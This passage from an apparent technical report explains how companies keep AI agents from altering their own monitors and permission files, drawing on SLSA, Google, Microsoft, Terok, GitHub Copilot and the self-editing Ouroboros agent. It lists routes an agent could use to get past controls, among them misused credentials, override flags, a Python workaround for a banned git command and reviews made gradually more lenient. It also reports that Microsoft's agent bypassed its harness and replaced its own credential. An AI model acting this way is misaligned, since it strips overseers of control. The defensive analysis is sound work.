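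The 54.6% is a rough figure, with a 95% interval from 35.6% to 70.6%. Hossen chose the repositories because their entrypoints lead to other files, so the share among software projects in general may be lower. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 missed commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Even the low end of the interval would be a serious problem for a company that relied on the entrypoint alone. Hossen points out that rules requiring a special review when somebody edits a particular file have the same problem. A merge rule that named only the monitor's main source file would therefore have it too.

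As a defence, Hossen proposes that the program that checks approvals compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify. That source could be the record some tools keep of the files they read, or a manifest in the repository that lists the relevant files and is itself subject to review. The simplest method is to protect whole directories, but in two of the three multi-file cases Hossen tested with agents, one relevant file was outside the directories that held the rest.

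Hossen would use an agent's list of what to protect only as a proposal, even though the agent has already read the repository. He tested OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code on four tasks. The agents covered every relevant file in 59 of 62 runs but named exactly the audited set in only 24. Across 16 runs on one Terraform deployment, they produced five different sets, and in two runs the set contained no Terraform files. The good and bad records looked the same, so a checker could not have told them apart. People find the task hard too. When Hossen audited 30 draft sets, he left 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and excluded 10, seven of them because he could not complete the set.

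An authority set is narrower than a protected set because it covers only files in the repository. It doesn't include the credential store, the login system or a flag set on a web page. It would have included Anthropic's flag only if the flag was in a repository file that the classifiers' configuration led to. It does give a company a checkable way to do part of step 2. For each control, the files that its build and deployment read belong on the list, and tools can often report them.

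### Too small or too large

If the protected set is too small, the agent or an attacker can disable a control without changing anything protected, but a set that is too large makes routine work wait for the control pipeline's approvers.

How much review a large set requires depends heavily on what is in it. In Hossen's policy repositories, where the authority set held rules about which changes to allow, only 20 of 1,034 commits touched it. Where it held reusable steps for automated workflows, 131 of 277 did. If a company merges 200 changes a day, its approvers would have to review about four a day at the first rate and about 95 at the second. They would have time to read four changes closely, but with 95 they would be in much the same position as the service reviewer in the opening example, who missed four lines among thirty files. An oversized set therefore takes up the approvers' time and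 can also weaken the review that the company set it up to provide.

Still, a company will usually notice when the protected set is too large, because engineers complain when their work is held up. A missing item may go unnoticed, as Anthropic's flag did for eleven months. This is a reason to start with a wide set and remove an item only when somebody can name the pin, signature or interface that makes its removal safe. Otherwise the set will tend to shrink over time, because engineers will complain about items that are in it but probably not about items that are missing.

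The company also has to repeat the procedure when its systems change. If an engineer later connects the monitor to a new settings service, the old list will not include that service, and the agent may already have permission to edit it. The safest time to check is when somebody proposes the connection, since it requires a change to the monitor and so has to go through the control pipeline anyway. The approver can then ask who can change the new service before the monitor depends on it.

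## How a control travels from commit to production by its own route

Once a company has decided what belongs in its protected set, it needs a route to production that the agent can't use. Suppose the company from the opening example wants its agent to help with billing faults. An engineer adds one line to the permission file to let the agent read the invoice database but not write to it. The gateway, the small program that carries out the agent's tool calls, will apply the line as soon as it loads the new file. That one line opens every customer's invoices to the agent, so the company wants to be sure that the gateway loads exactly the file its approvers agreed to.

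### One line on its way to the gateway

The engineer commits the line and opens a pull request. Because the file is in the protected set, the repository's merge rule requires the control pipeline's approvers to sign off. Their approval has to apply to the final version of the request, or somebody could get a harmless line approved and change it before the merge. The repository also has to block rewrites of its history, so that nobody can merge a line, release it and then erase the evidence.

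The repository must identify who made the change. In Git, the most widely used version control program, the author's name on a commit is only text that the author's computer fills in, so an agent could put an engineer's name on its work. The repository should therefore record which account submitted the commit, though this helps only if the agent has its own account. If the agent runs on the engineer's laptop and uses her login, the record will show her account whether she or the agent made the change.

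After the merge, the control pipeline's build server fetches the commit directly from the repository, checks that the file is well formed and packages it as an artefact. It does this even for one line of settings, because if engineers copied the file straight to the gateway, nothing would connect that copy with the version the approvers read.

The build server links the artefact to its source by writing provenance, a record that contains the artefact's digest and names the repository, the commit, the build instructions and any parameters set for the build. It signs the record with a private key. The digest exposes any later change to the artefact, and the signature exposes any change to the record. The build steps are ordinary commands from the repository, so they must not have access to the key. Otherwise, anyone who can edit those commands could add one that copies it.

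Before the production platform installs the artefact, an admission check compares its provenance with what the company expects for this package. The permission file should come from the main branch of the company's repository, and the control pipeline's build server should have built it with the usual instructions. A stricter check also rejects the artefact if its provenance lists an unrecognised build parameter.

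The gateway then loads the file on a machine where the agent has no write access. The earlier checks only cover the file as it was when installed, so they would not help if the agent could edit it afterwards.

Each step depends on a credential, and the agent could do something different with each one:

| Step | Who holds the credential | What the agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source storage | The repository's administrators | Switch off the merge rule, merge its own line and switch the rule back on |
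| Author identity | Each engineer and approver | Approve its own change from a second account |
| Build | The build server's service account | Swap the permission file while the build is running |
| Provenance and signing | A part of the build server that runs no build steps | Sign a file that nobody reviewed and record a false source for it |
| Admission check | The owners of the list of expected values | Add its own repository to the accepted sources |
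| Deployment | The control pipeline's deployment system | Reinstall an older, looser permission file whose signature is still valid |
| Runtime location | The gateway's administrators | Overwrite the file after it has passed every check |

An agent could do the least damage with the deployment credential, because the admission check would still reject anything the control pipeline did not build. A company can also make the check refuse older versions, but it then needs another way to undo a bad release. The signing key is much more dangerous, because an agent that held it could make an unreviewed file look like a reviewed one. The admission check would accept the file, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

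### What the SLSA levels guarantee

These steps largely follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way to users. It groups its requirements into tracks, each with ascending levels. The build track covers what happens between the source code and the finished artefact. In version 1.2, released in November, SLSA (2025) added a source track, which covers how people write, review and store the code. The levels in SLSA's *Build* and SLSA's *Source* would do the following for the permission file:

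| Level | What it requires | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned | It can catch honest mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform that writes and signs the provenance | It can detect changes to the artefact after the build |
| Build 3 | Isolation of each build from other builds and from the signing key | One build cannot tamper with another or forge its provenance |
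| Source 1 | A version control system | It can identify the exact version of the file |
| Source 2 | A permanent history and a signed record of each change | Nobody can quietly erase a change or disguise who submitted it |
| Source 3 | Continuous enforcement of the company's own rules | It has evidence that the merge rule was in force |
| Source 4 | Agreement by two trusted persons to every change on a protected branch | Nobody can change the file alone |

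Source 3 requires rules to be enforced continuously. If an administrator switches a rule off, even for a minute, the company can no longer claim that the rule covered the branch throughout, and has to start the claim again from a later version.

SLSA's build levels give limited protection to a company with coding agents. Its instructions for checking provenance against expected values assume an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository, whereas a coding agent writes to the repository routinely. In the opening example, the single pipeline could have met Build Level 3 and still released the agent's four-line edit to the monitor, with accurate provenance for the edit.

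SLSA's Source 4 would have helped a little. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so the agent would not have counted as one of the two, and the company would have needed a second reviewer. But both reviewers could have come from the service team, since the specification has no separate category of approvers for controls. It also does not address reviewers who approve changes without reading them.

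The company can close part of this gap by defining its own SLSA source property. The names of these properties begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`, and the source control system includes them in a signed statement about each version of the code when it has enforced the corresponding rule. The company might define `ORG_SOURCE_CONTROL_APPROVED` to mean that the merge rule for protected files was in force. The admission check for the permission file would then require this property as well as the right build. Without it, the two pipelines' changes would be hard to tell apart in a shared repository, because the provenance for both would list the same repository and branch.

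SLSA also lets a company exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review, for instance a program that proposes routine library updates. The exemption requires that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. The agent in the example seems unlikely to qualify, because it edits its own harness's code and anyone who files a bug report can influence what it does.

SLSA recommends that teams share a few build platforms, because securing each one takes a lot of manual work. This seems to conflict with giving the controls a small build server of their own. Build 3 makes sharing reasonable because it requires a fresh environment for every build and prohibits any build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses. For example, the agent's build could not leave an altered compiler for the monitor's build to use.

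But Build 3 does not protect against somebody who can change the build platform, so whether the two pipelines can share one depends on who maintains it. If a company rents a hosted build service that its agent cannot modify, the pipelines can probably share it, with separate projects and identities. If the company runs its own build platform and the agent helps maintain the platform's code, the controls need a separate platform.

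### Google's check before a program gets its identity

Google developed a similar system internally and later contributed key concepts from it to SLSA. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the system works. Borg starts and runs hundreds of thousands of programs, which it calls jobs, on Google's production machines. According to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work on security at Google, the company was still using Binary Authorization in November 2025.

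Every job runs under a service identity, which it needs in order to reach data or other services. The service's owners write a policy that defines which code and configuration may run under that identity, and changing the policy itself requires a code review. By default, a job has to meet three conditions:

- Google can trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
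- The build system took the code from a specified location in the company's repository, which generally means that somebody reviewed it.
- The job's configuration, including its command-line flags, went through the same review process as code.

When someone asks Borg to start a job, its central controller checks the job against the policy before issuing the cryptographic credentials that prove the job's identity. If the job fails this check, Borg does not start it, even if the person or program making the request normally has permission to deploy that service.

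Tying the check to the identity would be useful for the gateway in the example, because the company could make the agent's tools accept requests only from the gateway's identity. If the agent started an altered copy of the gateway, the copy would have no identity and could not use the tools, so the company would not have to find and delete every altered copy.

If an engineer can turn off the monitor with a command-line flag, setting that flag at deployment needs the same review as editing the monitor's code. That review does not cover a flag that the monitor fetches from another service while it is running, so that service has to be in the protected set.

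Google built the system to stop an employee, or somebody using an employee's account, from acting alone to reach user data. It works the same way whether the person is malicious, has lost control of an account or received access by mistake, so an agent fits this model fairly well. But a change usually needs approval from one engineer other than the author, including approval from the system's owners. If one team owns both the monitor and the service, that team's approval satisfies the policy, so a company that copies Google's mechanism still has to give the controls different owners.

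A developer can also override the check in an emergency by using a special flag and giving a written justification. Google logs the job and notifies its central security team and the service's owners. A separate process checks running jobs at least once a day and alerts the owners to any that break the current policy, but the owners have to deal with the problem themselves. An agent with access to the emergency flag could therefore run an unreviewed monitor until a person reacted. A company that uses agents to repair outages should not give them access to the flag, even though they would have the most use for it during an outage.

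Google also makes an exception for some iterative machine learning work, where it considers human review before deployment a poor fit and uses other controls, which it does not describe. A company that trains models may do a lot of this work, and would need to make sure that its agent controls are not exempted from review merely because they run on the same research machines.

### Four degrees of separation

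Companies can separate the two pipelines to different degrees. These are four common arrangements, from the easiest to the most demanding:

| Arrangement | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected paths in a shared repository | A service reviewer cannot approve the agent's edit to a control | An administrator can lift the rule, and the agent pipeline can still overwrite the control in production | A list of paths and a group of approvers |
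| A separate repository | The agent cannot merge anything into the controls' repository, including new files that a path list might miss | The agent pipeline can still overwrite the control in production if the deployment credential is shared | A second set of access rules and a way to coordinate changes that affect both repositories |
| Separate build and deployment identities | The agent pipeline cannot sign or install a control | An administrator of the shared cloud account can grant either identity to anyone | A signing key, a deployment credential and an admission check for controls |
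| A separate administrative account and team | The service's administrators, and any agent using their access, cannot change the controls or the rules that protect them | The control team can still make mistakes, and both accounts may depend on the same login system | A second cloud account and enough people to run it |

A company doesn't have to adopt them in this order. The one in the example reasonably combines protected paths and separate identities with a single repository. Moving the monitor into another repository would protect new files automatically, but it would also split a change such as the new `commands` field into two pull requests that have to go out in the right order.

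Giving each pipeline its own identity brings the biggest improvement. Paths and repositories determine what the agent can merge, but an agent pipeline that holds a shared deployment credential can install any file on the production machines, wherever it came from. This could happen by accident, for example if the agent edits a deployment script so that the service's release copies an old permission file over the new one.

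How much separation a company needs depends mainly on the threat. Protected paths are probably enough against honest mistakes. The company also needs to block controls from the agent pipeline from entering production if it wants to guard against planted instructions. If the agent has administrator access, perhaps because it manages the company's cloud servers, only a separate account prevents it from changing the controls.

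SLSA warns that access settings are in practice "almost impossible to get right and keep right", because people receive too much access and configurations change. This is the main reason to check signed provenance even when the settings appear to leave only one route to production. If somebody mistakenly gives the agent pipeline access to the gateway's machines, the admission check should still reject a permission file that the pipeline built.

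### Keeping a running control out of the agent's reach

A separate release route protects the next version of a control, but the version already running also needs protection, especially when the agent can execute commands on the same machine. A monitor that runs as part of the harness shares the harness's memory, files and often user account. A command the agent runs there might edit the monitor's files or stop its process without going through a pipeline.

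Microsoft moved its controls for this reason. Its Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, and the first design kept the harness, tools, credentials and any code the model wrote on one machine. Microsoft's 2026 account of the redesign says that in an early test, with no attacker involved, the agent bypassed its harness and replaced the credential it had been given with one it had obtained itself. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the same process would not have solved the problem, because the supervised code could interfere with them.

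In the new design, the harness stays in a trusted environment, while the model's code and tools run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The agent can install packages and run anything inside the microVM, but it can reach the harness only through a narrow interface. The network blocks every outside connection that Microsoft has not allowed.

The tools still have to log in to other services, so Microsoft gives them a placeholder instead of the real credential. When a request leaves the microVM, a proxy outside it checks that the request comes from the right tool call, goes to the approved destination and performs the approved operation. The proxy then exchanges the placeholder for a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, and would be useless if the agent saved it to a file for later or sent it to somebody else.

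Microsoft still relies on people for decisions that the boundary cannot make. The agent can read without approval, but a person must consent to every change, and deletions are blocked. The company is building a system to let low-risk changes proceed automatically, which it calls the least settled part of the design. It also recently found that the agent could carry out a blocked action through another channel the check did not cover, so the check did not meet Anderson's condition that a reference monitor is always invoked. Microsoft gives no figures for how often the boundaries stop something, so its account is better evidence that the old design was unsafe than that the new one is sufficient.

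Isolation at run time cannot replace a separate release route, as the comparison with the example company also shows. Microsoft counts the harness as part of the trusted side. If an agent could write and release changes to that harness, it could get past the microVM at the next deployment.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) applies the same principle on a programmer's own computer. Its open-source system, Terok, treats the model, any instructions planted in what it reads and all the code it writes as untrusted. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment that shares the computer's operating system kernel. An experimental mode uses a microVM instead. A firewall and a credential store run outside the agent's environment.

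Terok's Git gateway is its closest equivalent to a release pipeline. The agent never connects to the team's real repository. It works with a local copy, where it can commit, create branches and merge freely, and a person decides which of the results to forward. The agent therefore has no credential for sending a change toward production. The person needs to check only the finished change, not each step.

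Vyskočil and colleagues prefer such boundaries to lists of forbidden commands, because agents find other ways to do the same thing. They mention reports of agents that were barred from using the `git` command and reached the same functions through a Python program. The permission file in the example has this weakness if it only lists commands. A rule against writing to the invoice database is much stronger when the gateway's database credential is read-only.

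Terok does not protect against an agent that escapes from the container. It also relies on the user to notice bad code before forwarding it, which its developers admit is difficult if the agent is trying to hide something. They describe the design and the software but do not test how well Terok withstands an agent.

### Limits and settings in coding agents

Some of these protections are built into commercial coding agents. GitHub, which hosts software repositories, offers Copilot cloud agent, which can work on a task and open a pull request by itself. In its documentation, GitHub lists the limits that apply by default:

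- The agent can push to only one branch, usually a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`.
- It cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review.
- The person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either.
- Automated workflows do not run on its changes until somebody with write access has approved them.

The restriction on the requester closes a loophole in two-party review. Without it, one engineer could tell the agent what to write and then approve the result, so two names would appear on a change that only one person had considered. The restriction on workflows protects the build step. A repository's workflow files often contain its build and deployment instructions and may run with access to its credentials. If the agent's branch could start them immediately, an edited workflow might use those credentials before anyone reviewed the edit.

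Administrators can relax this last restriction and let workflows run automatically, which saves reviewers time but would be risky in a repository whose workflows can reach the control pipeline's credentials. By default, GitHub also treats an edit to a monitor like any other edit. The agent has to obey the repository's branch protections, but the company must still write the rule that routes changes in protected files to the right approvers.

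GitHub can enforce these limits on its own servers, which the agent cannot access. An agent that runs on an engineer's laptop is harder to restrict, because it normally has the engineer's permissions and can edit any file she can. Its settings may come from several places, such as a file in the project, a file in her home directory and a central file that the company manages. The agent may be able to change the first two, so the central file has to take priority.

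A safe way to combine the managed, user and project files is to allow an action only if all three permit it. Suppose the company's managed file permits reading code, running tests and opening pull requests, and the user file permits everything. The agent then edits the project file so that it permits reading code, running tests and deploying to production. The agent can still read code and run tests, but it can no longer open pull requests, and it still can't deploy. If the project file instead replaced the other two, which is convenient for projects with unusual needs, the edit would have allowed the agent to deploy.

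Microsoft follows a similar principle for users of its shared agent. The environment may reduce the authority a person brings to a task, but the agent must never increase it.

The managed file also needs protection from editing. An administrator's account can own it, or the agent's sandbox can make it read-only. Any script the settings specify for the agent's software to run needs the same protection, since an agent that can rewrite the script can change what the control does without editing the settings. Many software engineers have administrator rights on their laptops, and an agent allowed to use those rights can still change the managed file.

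For this reason, a company should treat managed settings as a control and ship them through the control pipeline, but keep the most important limits off the laptop. A ban on pushing to the main branch belongs in the repository's own rules, where it applies even if somebody alters the settings or installs a different agent. Terok offers a similar safeguard on the laptop. It runs the unmodified command-line versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot inside its container, so an agent that disabled every check in its own software would still face the same firewall and Git gateway.

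## Who may approve a change to a control

The control pipeline's signatures and checks ensure that the gateway runs exactly what the approvers agreed to. If the approvers agree to a harmful change, the pipeline delivers it just as reliably. The company therefore has to decide whose approval counts, which is harder when one AI model may have written the change and another may be reviewing it.

### Two-party review and separation of duties

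When an agent writes a change, two-party review needs two human reviewers, because the agent does not count as one of the two trusted people. Under SLSA's rules, their approval applies to only one branch, so a loose permission file approved for a test branch needs a new review before it can move to the main branch. SLSA (2025) described the two-person requirement as controversial in its own community, which had earlier postponed it.

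*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a requirement on separation of duties, AC-5. An organisation must identify duties that one person should not combine and set account permissions to match. This is meant to prevent anyone from abusing their authority without an accomplice. In NIST's example, the people who administer access rules should not also administer the audit records.

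Two-party review checks each change, while separation of duties limits what one person can do over time. Suppose two engineers can both edit the agent's permission file and its log, and they review each other's changes. If one of them gets a bad permission past the other, he can also propose a change that stops the log from recording its use. If only someone else can edit the log, he has to fool or recruit a third person.

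CM-5 restricts who may change a system. One of its optional additions, dual authorization, requires two qualified people to approve and implement changes to components the organisation names, and the protected set is an obvious candidate. NIST expects both people to be able to judge whether the change is correct and to be accountable for it. It also suggests rotating the job among people to make collusion harder.

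The reviewer in the opening example would have failed the test of skill. He knew the service well, but nobody had asked him to understand the monitor. A second reviewer from his team would probably have added little beyond another name on the approval.

### How a repository enforces approval

Many repositories list the right approvers as code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists each path with its owners. GitHub reads the copy on the branch that will receive the change, so an agent cannot make itself an owner of the monitor and use that status in the same pull request. It could still change CODEOWNERS in one pull request and the monitor in the next, so CODEOWNERS needs owners too.

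By default the list only suggests reviewers. An administrator has to turn on a separate rule to make an owner's approval compulsory. SSW, a software consultancy, says the list can also fail without any warning in the pull request. For example, if a line contains a team's name but no path, GitHub treats the name as a path that nobody owns.

GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes the rules an administrator can combine. For the monitor, the most useful are:

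| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum number of approvals | Merging without review | Anyone who can write to the repository may be able to approve |
| Approval by a code owner | Approval only by people who do not own the file | If a file has several owners, any one of them is enough |
| Approval by a named team for certain paths | Approval only by people outside that team | A later line in the list of paths can exclude a file again |
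| Cancelling approvals when the change is edited | Adding four lines after the review | Approvers may skim a change they have already read |
| Approval by someone other than the last person to edit | A reviewer adding a line and approving it alone | Older approvals of earlier versions still count |

If the company lists both the service team and the control team as code owners of the monitor, the service team can approve a change alone. Under the rule for named teams, the company can instead require two approvals from the control team, which comes close to NIST's dual authorization.

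Some of the defaults are also too permissive for a repository that an agent can write to. Anyone with write access, including an automated tool, can report that a required test has passed, unless an administrator names the one application whose reports count. If a reviewer asks for changes and then becomes unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, unless an administrator has restricted this. Administrators can also let particular teams or applications bypass the rules, and an agent with that permission would face no review.

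### Who counts as a separate party

All these rules assume that two accounts belong to two independent people, which is not true of an engineer and the agent she instructs.

For this reason, GitHub lets neither Copilot cloud agent nor the person who requested its work approve the pull request. The requester can click "approve", but according to GitHub this does not count toward the required number of approvals, and somebody else has to give one. The same restriction applies to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after an event. GitHub attributes their pull requests to the person who created the automation, who cannot approve them either. Otherwise an engineer could set up a nightly job to write code and approve it each morning as if a colleague had written it.

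NIST similarly limits access for both users and "processes acting on behalf of users." But GitHub's rule excludes only the requester, so a teammate with the same deadline and no knowledge of the monitor can still approve the request.

Deciding who may approve a change is harder when the reviewer is also an AI model. In late August, GitHub (2026) announced that its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, could automatically review pull requests by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Five days later, GitHub added an option to let the reviewer's approval count toward the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and a new commit cancels the approval just as it cancels a person's.

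GitHub still requires a human to review and merge the cloud agent's drafts. But a company that requires two approvals and turns on both features should check whether Copilot can give one of those approvals to code that Copilot wrote. For the protected set, requiring approvals from members of the control team is safer than only counting approvals.

### How much a second reviewer adds

The choice of second reviewer matters because two reviewers may miss the same harmful changes. Suppose Ana and Ben each miss 20% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, Ben misses 20% of the changes that got past Ana, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% pass both. But some changes are hard for everyone to judge. If Ben misses 60% of the changes that got past Ana, 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% pass both.

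| Out of 100 harmful changes | Ana catches | Ben catches from the rest | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Ben misses 60% of what Ana missed | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| Ben misses everything Ana missed | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Ben is equally good in all three rows if we test him alone. In the middle row, he misses 12 of the 20 changes that Ana missed and 8 of the 80 that she caught, which is still 20 out of 100. A company that measures each reviewer separately cannot tell which row describes its reviewers.

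An AI reviewer built on the same model as the author probably falls in one of the lower rows. A coding agent usually checks its own work before it opens a pull request, so it takes Ana's place. Suppose it makes 100 harmful edits and corrects 80 of them itself. The remaining 20 are the ones this model finds hard to recognise. If a second copy of the model misses 60% of them, 12 reach production, three times as many as the company would expect from the reviewer's overall record.

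A person with a much worse record could do better than the second copy. Someone who missed half of all harmful changes, independently of the agent, would let 10 of the 20 through. In this example, any independent reviewer who misses fewer than 60% of harmful changes is more useful.

The 60% is invented, and the true figure will vary with the models and the kind of change. It could be close to 100% if someone has planted instructions in the code that mislead every copy of the model in the same way. A company can estimate the figure for ordinary mistakes by giving the author and the reviewer the same deliberately faulty changes and counting how many both accept. A reviewer model from another developer may overlap less with the author, but the company would need to measure that too.

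### A test on permission code

Kwon (2026) argues in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* that a model tends to repeat in review the reasoning error that produced a defect, but does not measure how often this happens. The paper's experiments address another possible remedy, giving the AI reviewer a better procedure. They are particularly relevant here because the code under review consisted of controls.

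Kwon, an independent researcher, took five files of up to 219 lines each from open-source agent frameworks. They included a list of permitted commands, a module that asks the user to approve dangerous commands, and another that uses a model to decide whether a tool only reads data. Before any AI review, a quality-assurance engineer read the files and recorded eight defects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed each file in two ways. In the structured review, it examined design, security, interfaces and maintainability in turn, then challenged its own findings. In the unstructured review, it followed a short instruction to find all design and security defects.

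The two reviews reported similar numbers of problems, 49 and 47. In one case, the code passed on a user's approval for a single session under the label for permanent approval. This is the sort of error that tests easily miss, because both labels are valid. (Graders who did not know which review had reported it later rated it as minor.) Against the engineer's eight defects, the structured review seemed better, so Kwon repeated the comparison with three separate passes and a grader that could not see which method had produced each review:

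| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| First run, full matches | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| First run, full or partial matches | 5 of 8 (62%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Repeat, full matches | 6 of 24 (25%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Repeat, full or partial matches | 11 of 24 (46%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

The apparent advantage in full matches almost disappeared. In the first run, both reviews took place in the same session, so one could have influenced the other, and whoever graded them knew which was which.

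Kwon then registered a larger test in advance, with 184 runs, 16 known defects and two sizes of model. When partial matches counted, the structured prompt found 7.3 percentage points fewer defects than a one-sentence prompt, with a 95% interval from 14.6 fewer to 1.0 fewer. When only full matches counted, the difference was no longer clear, but the larger model found 16.7 points more than the smaller one. A company would be unwise to treat a long checklist as a substitute for a better reviewer. (The structured prompt was also far longer, so the test cannot separate the effect of structure from that of length.)

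Every version missed many defects, which is the most worrying result for control pipelines. Even with the checklist, the model fully identified only a quarter of the defects on the engineer's list in the repeat, so the 20% miss rate in the calculation above may be too low. The comparison is loose, however, because some of the eight defects concerned tidiness rather than safety, and finding every fault in an old file is harder than judging four changed lines. One person connected with the research wrote the list, and other experts might have chosen different defects.

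Both reviews missed the same three defects in every pass. All three were in an agent's instruction file, which stopped partway through and contained unfilled placeholders. The engineer noticed them easily. Ordinary code scanners did not make up for the misses. Semgrep found nothing in the four files of program code, and another scanner flagged one suspicious error handler. This limited evidence suggests that a person and a model review better together than two models do.

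### Ouroboros, an agent that edits its own core

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own harness and then runs on the new version. It is one of the more developed attempts to let an agent change itself under review, and it shows which parts of that review an agent can safely edit.

The owner chooses how much the agent may change. In "light" mode it cannot edit its own repository. In "advanced" mode it can make ordinary edits but not touch the files that govern it. In "pro" mode it can edit those too, subject to review. Each change then goes through the following steps:

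1. A program runs fixed checks, for instance on version numbers and data boundaries.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the exact change.
3. A panel of several AI models reviews the change against a written constitution. If too few of them respond, the change cannot pass.
4. The program computes the fingerprint again and cancels the commit if anything has changed in the meantime.

In one setting, another AI reviewer looks at the whole repository, which could reveal that a harmless-looking edit disables something elsewhere. The owner also chooses whether to use this setting or a cheaper one that skips this step.

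A separate supervisor starts the agent and can halt it, replace it or roll it back. The supervisor reads the owner's stop command before the agent processes any message, so the agent has no chance to argue or delay. The spending limit is also outside the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools. In this report's terms, the supervisor is in the protected set.

The longest-running public copy, Hope, had been operating for 161 days by 6 August. Members of the public talked to it and pointed out faults, but the agent decided which changes to pursue. It made 1,085 commits that modified itself, and its reviewers considered 1,522 attempted edits. They recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. The reviewers clearly don't approve changes automatically, but the block rate does not show how many harmful changes they approved or how many good ones they blocked. The team also reports that the agent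 never resisted a shutdown, which is encouraging, though the evidence covers one agent over five months.

Ouroboros scored very well on several coding and computer-use benchmarks, including 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The team froze the agent's code for those tests, so the scores are evidence of its ability and not of the quality of its self-review.

The agent can change part of the review process, because the logic and prompts for reviews are in the repository it edits. If the panel approves a change that makes future reviews slightly more lenient, the next change gets a more lenient review. Every change could follow the rules, and the result could still be a review process that the owner would never have accepted at the start. The constitution requires extra review for changes to the limits of the process, but AI models apply that rule too.

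One of the team's success stories shows the problem. Hope's in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long for the model to read. The agent traced the fault and wrote a new program to select the material, giving priority to files that many other parts of the code depend on. This meant the agent decided how to choose what its reviewers see, and a short permission file that few other files refer to could rank low.

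Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that AI reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. They also argue that the agent may develop its own means of recovery, but the supervisor must keep the power to stop it. If the company in the opening example adopted this design, it would need to move the review logic to the supervisor's side as well.

### Should agents propose changes to controls?

Hope's repair is also an argument for letting agents work on controls. The agent found a fault in its own oversight and fixed it, perhaps sooner than a person would have. Monitors and permission files have bugs like any other software, and a control may not work until an engineer fixes them. The agent may also understand the fault best, since it has just run into it. In Kwon's first run, the model listed nearly 50 possible problems in files where the engineer had recorded eight, although graders later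 judged some of them to be wrong.

Companies also drop human approval to save time. Copilot has an option to run workflows without approval because, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), waiting for a person delays finding out whether tests pass. A company with a broken monitor will feel similar pressure to fix it without waiting for approval.

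The main objection is that people stop checking an author who is nearly always right. Suppose one in 500 of the agent's changes to controls is harmful and the approvers read four a day. They will see a harmful one about every 125 working days, or twice a year. By then they will have approved hundreds of good changes in a row, and reading the next one as carefully as the first would take unusual discipline. They may also anchor on the agent's explanation of what the change does. Kwon adds that the value of careful review declines as the number of changes rises. A better agent makes this worse in one respect, because its rare harmful changes will look more like its good ones.

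A rule that only people may write changes to controls would be hard to enforce. An engineer can ask an agent for a fix, copy it into her own editor and submit it under her own name. The repository then shows a human author, and GitHub's rule that the requester cannot approve the change no longer helps, because the record contains no request. A ban could therefore leave approvers reviewing as much agent-written code as before, with less information about where it came from.

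The more workable position is that agents may propose changes to controls, but only people outside the agent's chain of delegation may approve them. The chain includes everyone whose instructions led to the change and every agent that worked on it. For example, if an engineer sets up an automation that starts an agent, and that agent hands part of the job to another agent, the chain includes the engineer, both agents, and a colleague who earlier rewrote the automation's instructions.

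For a change to the monitor, the company might apply the rule like this:

| Possible approver | Does the approval count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, under any account | No | It would be approving its own work |
| Another copy of the same model | No | It probably shares the author's blind spots |
| A model from another developer | No, but it can block the change | Its mistakes may differ, but nobody can hold it accountable |
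| The engineer who requested the change | No | The agent acted on her instructions |
| Another member of the service team | No | He is independent of the request but may not understand the monitor |
| A control-team member who had no part in the request | Yes | She is independent of it and qualified to judge it |

The same rule applies when the control team uses agents. If one member asks an agent to repair the monitor, a different member has to approve the result. Companies will also have to decide how indirect a request can be and still disqualify someone from approving the change, since a chief executive who tells everyone to use agents has in some sense requested all their work. A sensible limit is to exclude only people who could have influenced the content of that particular change.

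This arrangement still depends on the approver reading carefully. An AI reviewer can help, but it can also make the approver less careful. If she misses 20% of harmful changes by herself and the AI reviewer misses 60% of those, 12% get through. But if she reads less carefully because the AI has already checked the change, and misses 40%, then 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% get through, more than the 20% she would miss without the AI reviewer. The company can reduce this risk by having her record her decision before she sees the AI's verdict or the agent's explanation.

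## Keeping controls running, compatible and up to date

An agent can run without a working monitor even if the approvers read every change carefully and the control pipeline delivers exactly what they approved. An engineer might start the agent on a machine that has no monitor, or the monitor might be too old to handle the agent's newest tool. A company that ships its agent and monitor together at least gets matching versions. Once it releases them separately, it has to make sure that every running agent has a working, compatible monitor.

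### Checking for the monitor at launch

The platform that starts the harness is a better place to check for the monitor at startup than the harness itself, because the agent in the running example can edit the harness. Many companies use Kubernetes, an open-source platform that runs programs across a group of machines. It starts each program in a Pod, a unit of one or more containers that run together. Requests to create or change a Pod go through a central interface, where an administrator can add admission webhooks, which are small services that alter or reject requests.

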